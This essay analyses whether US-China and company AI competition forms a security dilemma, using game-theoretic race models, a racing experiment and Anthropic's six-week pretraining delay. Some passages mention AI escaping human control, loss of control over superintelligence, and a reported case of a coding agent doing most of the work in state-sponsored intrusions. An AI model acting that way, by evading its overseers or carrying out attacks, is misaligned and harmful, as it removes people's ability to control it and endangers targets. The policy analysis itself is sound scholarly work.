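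The anarchy between states affects companies indirectly. Arbel and Tokson describe how lobbyists supported a proposed ten-year ban on U.S. state AI laws by arguing that regulation would slow America in its competition with China. If such arguments succeed, companies will cut corners partly because their own government fears a foreign rival. Someone looking only at the companies might then think no authority could regulate them, when their government had chosen not to.

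Competition between an American company and a Chinese one is a harder case because they have no common government. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their models on its models' answers, allegedly collected in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing an American court's judgment in China. So something like anarchy exists between these companies, but Anthropic's potential losses are mostly commercial, unless the Chinese government puts the copied abilities to military use.

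### Whether a general-purpose technology counts as power

Tang's second condition requires some accumulation of power, and he has in mind power that states gather for defence but could use to attack. Tanks clearly qualify, but AI also has civilian uses, such as translating documents and helping design drugs, so a country that builds more of it is less obviously arming.

Scharre argued in 2021 that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He also denied that there was an AI arms race, using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace thought that military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, and by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. In the 2020 fiscal year the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget of just over $700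 billion.

Scharre was right about those figures, but Wallace's test is poorly suited to detecting an AI arms race of any kind. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent. To raise the budget by 10 per cent through AI alone, it would have had to spend an extra $70 billion, bringing its AI spending to fifteen times the previous level. A country could transform its armed forces with software long before its AI spending rose that much.

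Tang's condition does not require an arms race, and Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition much better than "arms race" did. In his example, one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can. Its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all of them could end up with wars that move too quickly for anyone to control. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly.

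Civilian AI arguably counts as power too. Scharre notes that in 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's was 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A Chinese official who knows this history has reason to worry about falling behind in a technology even if nobody has yet put it in a weapon.

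But if the condition covers everything that makes a country richer, including better schools, it excludes nothing. A more useful test is how quickly a government could put a technology to military use, and that has changed since 2021. In a 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also began a project to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models, and another to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to use commercial language models on both classified and unclassified networks.

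If the Pentagon can deploy a model a month after its release, private investment in that model is much closer to military power than it was when Scharre wrote. He thought counting private money would further weaken the case for an *arms* race, because most of it did not go into weapons. Companies still do not intend most of this money for weapons, but their intentions are now a weaker guide to what a rival has to fear.

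Armies have also used AI in combat since then. Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, notes that Israel has relied on it to identify and locate targets in Gaza, and that Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used it to guide swarms of drones. China has displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons. Commercial models have become useful for cyber operations too. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. The group did this with a product that programmers use every day and did not need a military AI programme.

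Two of the RAND contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, add that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that a rival could verify limits only through inspections intrusive enough to expose military and industrial secrets. This is a more severe form of the old problem of weapons that serve both attack and defence. AI therefore seems to meet Tang's condition when a government can readily put it to military use. By 2026 that includes the most advanced commercial models, even though most people use them for harmless purposes.

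### The dispute over whether there is a race

The main recent objection to calling AI competition a race differs from Scharre's. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line, such as the moon landing in the space race, and that AI has none. They also think a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first "reasoning" model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later.

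They admit that some leads last. A few firms have led for decades in the machines that make advanced chips, because that lead depends on factories and experience that a rival cannot download. They also consider whether AI could improve itself, so that a small lead grows very quickly. They doubt this would last, since hardware and electricity would still limit progress and China is adding electricity generation very fast. They may be right, but a government could fear even a temporary lead, because a rival that was far ahead for one year might do a good deal of damage in that time.

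Colin Kahl objects to the word "race" for another reason. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the two countries compete in several areas at once, including models, chips, global standards and robots, and that each could end up ahead in some of them. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, but the two countries' best models are already nearly equal for many everyday tasks. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

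Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. Rendall and colleagues fear that if Beijing comes to believe the story, China could start racing.

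All of these objections could be correct without ruling out a security dilemma. Two countries can frighten each other whether they compete in one contest or five, and even if they aren't racing. China may have no interest in superintelligence and still worry about American drones. Clear proof of a race would not establish a security dilemma either, because it would not show that either side was benign.

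Arbel and Tokson argue that if nobody can win by reaching a finish line first, the only way to win for good is to permanently disable the other country by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They doubt that American policymakers have thought this far. But the argument bears on Tang's remaining condition, because an official who wanted lasting victory and understood what it required would be malign by Tang's test.

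### What the United States wants

American officials say openly that they want to be ahead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In it, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In his memorandum on "Military AI Dominance", Hegseth tells officials that "speed wins", that they should treat obstacles as if the country were at war, and that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI with imperfect alignment, meaning AI that may not reliably do what people intend.

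None of this settles whether American intentions are malign, because a state can want superiority for defensive reasons, as Britain did at sea before 1914. Hegseth has also given a defensive reason, saying the United States must dominate military AI "so no adversary can exploit this technology", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

Much of the rest of the plan also fits a defensive reading, since it deals mainly with regulation, electricity, chip factories and worker training. Dodge and Hochberg, who want a tougher policy, complain that the plan mentions China only twice and never in connection with Beijing's political aims. They also quote a passage of American defence strategy envisaging a "decent peace" that China could accept and live under. A government that planned to cripple China would have little reason to write that unless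 it meant to deceive.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered another benign reason for wanting a lead. He argued that a country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the current administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe, and Hegseth's memorandum supports them, at least on military AI. Aschenbrenner's argument may explain why some Americans want dominance without explaining why their government does.

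The case against the United States begins with the word "unchallenged". Two rivals can both be secure, but neither can dominate the other if they are equals. Suppose we could measure military AI strength on a single scale. If each country felt safe with equality, both could stop at 100. If the United States felt safe only with twice China's strength, and China only with equality, they could never both feel safe. At 200 to 100, China would want to double its strength, and the United States would then want 400.

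That would be an example of Jervis's deep security dilemma, but it would not in itself show that the United States was malign. That depends on whether American leaders want China to be unable to attack successfully or unable to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which might let one country destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. James Fearon, another of the RAND contributors, thinks decoys and other countermeasures would defeat any such attempt. But if an American government tried to gain this ability in order to have China at its mercy, it would be deliberately threatening Chinese security even if the attempt failed.

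One line in Hegseth's memorandum points in that direction. He describes a project meant to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". This could mean little more than moving forces unpredictably. It could also mean deliberately making China feel less safe, as the American navy did to the Soviets in the 1980s with its publicised plans to hunt their submarines. The public description is a single sentence, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

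### Holding a rival back

Export controls are more revealing than slogans because they have costs. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy after the release of ChatGPT came to centre on slowing China's progress by restricting its access to advanced chips. The Trump administration continues this policy, at least on paper. The summary of its *AI Action Plan* calls for enforcing the controls more strictly, closing loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment, and getting allies to adopt similar measures.

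The policy is meant to leave the rival with less, whereas most arms programmes make a rival less secure as a side effect. In the earlier example of two states that share a mountain pass, the equivalent would be for one state to refuse to sell stone to the other and persuade all other suppliers to refuse too. If the neighbour wanted the stone for a wall, it would be easier to invade without it.

The best reply is that nobody has a right to buy American chips, and that the same chips could help China attack. A state that declines to arm a possible enemy is not threatening it. This seems right, and it would be strange to call a government malign for keeping its own technology at home. But the reply is weaker when the aim is to hold back China's whole economy, which goes well beyond denying it weapons. The policy does not cleanly separate these aims because the technology has both military and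 civilian uses.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Rendall and colleagues see this loosening of controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race. It is also some evidence against the harshest view of American aims, because a government determined to keep China helpless would probably not sell it such a chip. But Kahl explains the decision as a bet that China could buy "good enough" computing power from American companies without endangering America's lead. On that reading, the administration still wanted dominance but disagreed with its predecessor about how to keep it.

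Denying China chips can be dangerous whatever the intention. Mueller compares Chinese leaders who expect a decisive defeat in AI with the Japanese leaders of 1941, whose desperation led them into a disastrous war. Japan was already conquering its neighbours when the United States cut off its oil, so American intentions towards it were not obviously malign. Tang would look at what American officials intended by restricting chips and treat how desperate the Chinese became as a separate matter.

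### What China wants

China's public statements sound less threatening, although its 2017 plan also set the goal of becoming the world's leading AI power by 2030. Brown notes that the government justified this goal partly by pointing out that other advanced countries were using AI to protect their national security. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government predicted that warfare would become "intelligent", promised never to seek hegemony, and refused to renounce the use of force over Taiwan. Scharre mentions Chinese scholars who foresee a battlefield "singularity" in which combat moves too fast for human decisions, but American writers have a similar idea called "hyperwar".

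In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Someone who thinks China is benign can fairly easily reconcile its AI development with its calls for international regulation. China has far less computing power than the United States and faces export controls designed to maintain that gap, and a frightened state in that position would both build its own AI and ask for regulation.

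Dodge and Hochberg see the same proposals as a trap. They argue that China supports AI arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader down, and because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies obey. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They believe China wants to change the world order and is planning to invade Taiwan, so they consider negotiated limits a mistake and argue that the United States should instead deny China and its allies AI capability as broadly as possible.

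The paper's argument that China is behind does not show that China is hostile, because any state losing a competition, whether frightened or ambitious, would like the leader to slow down. A plan to cheat would be much better evidence, but the paper infers one from trade disputes and from the behaviour of other governments in other centuries. The section on Li's proposed organisation, which the paper says Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, interprets the organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules. That interpretation is plausible, but it does little to distinguish the two countries, because Washington also says it wants to set global AI standards.

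Taiwan is the most serious obstacle to calling China benign. Even if Beijing sincerely regards the use of force there as defensive, its threat to the island fairly clearly excludes China and Taiwan from a strict security dilemma. Whether it also excludes China and the United States depends on whether Chinese leaders are prepared to attack or coerce American forces to take the island. AI makes the Taiwan issue more pressing because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Tang classifies states, not technologies, so a peaceful AI programme would not by itself make China benign.

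### The verdict for states

Competition between the United States and China over AI meets two of Tang's conditions. The international system is anarchic, and both governments are building up AI that they could use to attack. Tang also requires that neither side have malign intentions. The evidence does not show this, and there are reasons to doubt it for both countries. Chinese leaders openly reserve the right to take Taiwan by force, and American leaders say they want a degree of superiority that would be hard to reconcile with Chinese security.

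Tang's condition is also demanding because both sides must meet it at once. Someone fairly optimistic about each country might see a 70 per cent chance that the United States is benign and a 60 per cent chance that China is. If the two judgements are independent, that person should put the chance that both are benign at only 42 per cent. A strict security dilemma is therefore possible but probably less likely than not, and it would be wrong to present one as an established fact.

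The United States would pass Tang's test if records showed that American officials used "dominance" to mean only a lead large enough to deter an attack, and would accept a China that could always retaliate. It would fail if they were seeking the power to disarm or coerce China, and China would then be right to arm. The answer for China depends on whether its leaders have decided to take Taiwan by force and to fight the United States for it if necessary. Tang's definition does not make clear how to classify a plan to use force only if Taiwan declared independence.

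If both countries passed Tang's test, their competition over AI would be a security dilemma in the full sense, and export controls would help make it worse. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about China, the United States does not face a security dilemma. If they are wrong, following their advice would be harmful, because a benign China would see a rival trying to deny it an essential technology and seeking what they call "escalation dominance".

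### The verdict for companies

AI companies under one government fail the first condition, so they are not in a strict security dilemma with one another. Miles Brundage warns in the RAND collection that competitive pressure is already leading them to cut corners on safety and security. This is a serious problem, and it can leave everyone worse off without anyone intending it. But the companies' government could restrain them, so the question is why it hasn't.

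Learning more about the companies' own intentions would not change this. Even if every chief executive wanted only safety, they would still have a government above them that could enforce an agreement between them. Learning about the government's intentions could matter. If it meant to stand aside while companies sabotaged one another's data centres, they would have to protect themselves, and it would then matter whether any of them was willing to attack first.

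For companies in different countries, it matters most whether a government intends to use a company's models against the other country. If it does, those models count as part of that state's power, whatever the company's managers want. American companies that supply the Pentagon are already partly in this position. They may be competing only for contracts, but officials in Beijing have to consider what the Pentagon could do with the models it buys.

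## AI competition as a problem of uncertainty and trust

Under Tang's definition, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States and China are in a security dilemma, because they cannot establish what either government intends. Booth and Wheeler's definition depends instead on whether leaders are unsure how to interpret a rival's moves and how to respond. Leaders have unusually good reasons to be unsure about both in the case of AI.

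### What a rival can see

Governments can see much of a rival's equipment. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would currently need enormous data centres, which foreign governments could easily observe. They could also monitor the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities. They can estimate a country's computing capacity if they know roughly how many chips it has.

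It is harder to tell what the computing has produced. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. When a company releases a model, foreigners can try it, but they learn only the minimum the company can do, since it may be using a better model internally. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who is ahead, and both enter a confrontation expecting to win.

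The purpose of all this is even harder to judge. A missile may be meant for deterrence or attack, but other states know that it is a weapon and roughly how far it can fly. A data centre could be used to design drugs in the morning and to look for weaknesses in another country's power grid in the afternoon, with no change visible from outside. An inspection that found only civilian work would therefore reveal little about how the centre was used on other days.

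AI also adds to the dilemma of interpretation, because a government needs to know whether its rival is being careful as well as whether it is planning an attack. A peaceful but careless rival could build an AI that nobody controls. Satellite photographs can't show a rival's intentions or how careful it is being.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China could spy on an American superintelligence project, it could steal the results and keep up, but if secrecy prevented spying, China might attack the project before the United States finished it.

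Americans who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about the dilemma of response. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he adds that if China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Their disagreement extends beyond China, since Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

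A government still weighing such arguments is in a dilemma by Booth and Wheeler's definition, whatever its rival intends. Dodge and Hochberg have already reached a conclusion about China, so a government that shared their view would face a strategic challenge instead.

### Three models of the race

Whether reassurance could work depends on which game the two countries are playing. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, with the row state's value first, are:

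| Race to superintelligence | Other refrains | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Build** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but building it alone is worth only 2. They argue that anything this powerful also endangers its builder. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might bomb the data centres first. If the rival did not, the builder might lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires progress too fast for others to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own country.

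With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will. This threshold is very low, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect. But they also give an example that implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The two outcomes are equally bad, so the United States builds. It would refrain only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would refrain too.

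The thresholds differ because in the table a race is almost as bad as being left behind, while in the example the state that builds first is probably safe. Katzke and Futerman would say that the example leaves out the risks of war and of a takeover at home. They may be right, but then their conclusion depends on how large those risks are.

They also assume that states want above all to survive. This is fair in a reply to people who say that America must race to protect itself, because those people assume it too, but it does not show that either government puts survival first. A state that valued dominance for its own sake might prefer building alone to mutual restraint.

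In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries without assuming how large the danger is. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In their model, exactly one country will develop it. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

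Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if it is less, a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating is worth 2. The table shows the payoffs for a small and a large danger.

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
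|---|---|---|
| **Baseline, c = 1** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate, c = 1** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **Baseline, c = 4** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Accelerate, c = 4** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

When c is 4, a country should keep to the baseline if it sees at least an even chance that the other will. In the stag hunt, the chance required is the value of speed divided by c, so it falls to 10 per cent when c is 20. Once the other country has accelerated, even a large c gives no reason to hold back, because both countries will suffer it anyway.

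The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, since its result is conditional. Abraham and colleagues also show that restraint can survive in the first case if AGI is far enough away, though it becomes harder the closer AGI seems. In this version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, restraint at c = 1 is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn 1 more.

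In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

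For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three outcomes. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. They are in a stag hunt if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and above that each does better to pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

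Unequal states can end up in a worse position. If C is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal speeds, the leader should pause and the follower should race, whatever the other does, so the leader could not persuade the follower to stop by setting an example.

Pausing looks attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model partly because a state that pauses can still win later, without any risk. If extra time made superintelligence only somewhat safer, a pause would be worth less.

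All three models rely on the same change in payoffs. A danger that falls on the builder as well as its rival makes building alone less attractive, and if the danger is large enough, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Which game best describes AI competition therefore depends mostly on how large the danger is compared with the prize, and nobody can measure either.

The models also share the assumption that both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and this could easily be wrong. A government that saw little danger in AI and expected it to cure diseases and enrich the country might want everyone to go faster. Two such governments would be in deadlock, and none of these models includes that case.

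### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race that starts from deadlock. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished the task. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. A player also earned the following amounts in each round:

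| Player's own choice | Other plays safe | Other plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each round was a deadlock because a player always earned more by choosing unsafe, and both players earned more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an expected total of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum, p, of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

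This risk changes the game as a whole. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, made up of half the prize and nine rounds at 1. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68(1 − p), so mutual safety pays more once p exceeds about 13 per cent. That does not make it stable, because a player who is always unsafe against a safe one can expect 121.6(1 − p), which is more than 59 until p reaches about 51 per cent. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the race would pass through several games as the danger grew:

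| Maximum risk, p | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | Stag hunt |
| Above 92% | Safe play is best whatever the other does |

Players were less sensitive to the risk than this suggests. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time on average when p was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

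Unsafe play at 90 per cent was not necessarily foolish, because players could mix safe and unsafe choices. Someone who played unsafe in one of nine rounds against an always-safe opponent would win by half a step, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Because even that small lead decided a large prize, the player could expect about 99 instead of 59.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which roughly doubled the odds. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe if both players had just been safe, but a simpler analysis found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance. They also added the 10 per cent group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities, so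 part of the gap between 64 and 56 per cent could be due to differences in who took part.

The experiment also differs from the three models in who faces the danger. Only a winner could suffer a setback in the experiment, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both countries. The experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's carelessness, but it provides little evidence of how they would act if one player's carelessness could ruin both.

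### Doubt about the danger

In Kydd's model, each state is unsure whether the other is a security seeker or hostile. With AI, each government may instead be unsure how dangerous the other thinks the technology is. Suppose two governments want only to be safe and both value speed at 2, as in the example above, but one thinks c is 4 and the other thinks it is 1. The first has stag hunt preferences and will hold back if it trusts the other enough, but the second has prisoner's dilemma preferences and will accelerate whatever the first does.

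Kydd would have to class a state that doubts warnings about loss of control of AI as hostile, but in Tang's terms it need not be malign. A country that builds a nuclear reactor near its border because its engineers think the design is safe may frighten its neighbour, and may be wrong, but it is not deliberately threatening anyone. The same is true of a government that speeds up AI development because it thinks those warnings are exaggerated. It would be malign if it wanted to use the AI to coerce others, or if it pretended not to care about the danger in order to extract concessions.

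Tang's categories have no obvious place for recklessness. A government that refused to look at evidence of danger would endanger other countries without meaning to. Those countries might care very little whether the danger was intended, but the remedy depends on it. Kydd's states keep their preferences throughout the game, whereas a state that doubted the danger might change its mind if it learned that AI was more dangerous than it had thought. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, so we cannot tell from their models how likely such a change is.

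Governments could also agree that AI is dangerous but have different dangers in mind. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He expected other companies to carry on whatever he did, much like a hunter in a stag hunt who assumes that everyone else will leave. But he feared losing his profession and living in a world where a few companies controlled the best AI. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control it. An American pause to work on safety would do little to ease those fears. Liu is one employee writing for himself, and his government may see things differently.

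### Signals of restraint

A government that wants to show it takes the danger seriously has to do something that a less worried government would not. Speeches don't meet this standard, and neither does publishing safety research, which almost anyone can do easily. Admitting foreign inspectors to its largest data centres would be more convincing, because a government that planned to train a superintelligence in secret would have to give up the plan, while one that was really holding back would lose only some privacy.

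Evidence about the technology can persuade a rival without being a costly signal. If Chinese researchers can repeat an American experiment in which an AI escapes human control, they do not have to trust the Americans who designed it. Warnings without evidence are easier to dismiss as a trick. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China wants limits because it is behind, and a Chinese official might equally suspect that Americans want limits in order to stay ahead.

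Anthropic has already faced this suspicion at home and abroad. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the proposal was genuine. An analysis from Fudan University treated it as part of a broader strategy that also included defence work and positioning in cybersecurity.

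A pause is also better evidence that a state fears AI than that it has good intentions. Even a malign state would pause if it thought it was about to lose control of its own AI, so two malign states could agree to a pause if both feared the technology enough.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects.

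Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This makes it better evidence of caution than the two-week training pause at OpenAI that Kahn (2026) reported in August, which followed a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A careless company might also stop after an embarrassing accident, but it would have less reason to stop without one.

It is hard to say how large a signal this was. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but a tiny fraction of the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks are needed.

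The first comparison measures what the company gave up, and the second measures what the world gained. These can differ because one company can lose ground to its competitors without slowing the field much. The first matters more for a costly signal, but the signal's credibility depends on whether a company that cared less about safety would have been less willing to make the same sacrifice. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not think the company had badly hurt itself, although the essay contained other announcements and share prices move for many reasons.

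One of those announcements was that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

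Kydd's two-round game gives a rough idea of what a larger signal would involve. If trust is 0.2, the first step has to matter between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the second. If the second step is a year-long pause by both countries, and the length of a pause measures what is at stake, the first would have to last about five to eight months. That could use up most or all of the lead over China that Amodei describes, so a pause long enough to be convincing might also be too risky, as Montgomery and Rosato would expect.

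For the Chinese government, however, the main problem is that a company made the decision to delay. Amodei can postpone Anthropic's training, but he cannot stop OpenAI or Google, or make promises for the United States. A Chinese official who found him completely sincere would still have learned very little about the US government, which ordered its armed forces to adopt new models within 30 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also complicates the message, because it argues for slowing down but warns that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

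A law that imposed a long waiting period on every American company would be a much better signal from the United States, because a government determined to win a race would be reluctant to pass it. Some people in the industry would welcome government action of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways to deliberately slow AI development. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

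### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Outsiders have no good way to confirm even Anthropic's delay, since its next model could come out late because training started in January or because something went wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Inspections between states also risk exposing military secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe pointed out. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out arms control for AI in general, but are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, and a state could keep these separate from the computers its armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could add to what satellites reveal.

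Katzke and Futerman's optimism depends on being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful if the same companies use the same data centres for both. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for pacing AI development do not yet exist.

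How good the tools must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping an agreement, and inspectors who would catch 70 per cent of violations find nothing. The state's trust should rise to about 77 per cent. That is far above the 11 per cent required in Katzke and Futerman's table but below the 90 per cent required in their example. To reach 90 per cent from the same starting point, the inspectors would need to catch about 89 per cent of violations.
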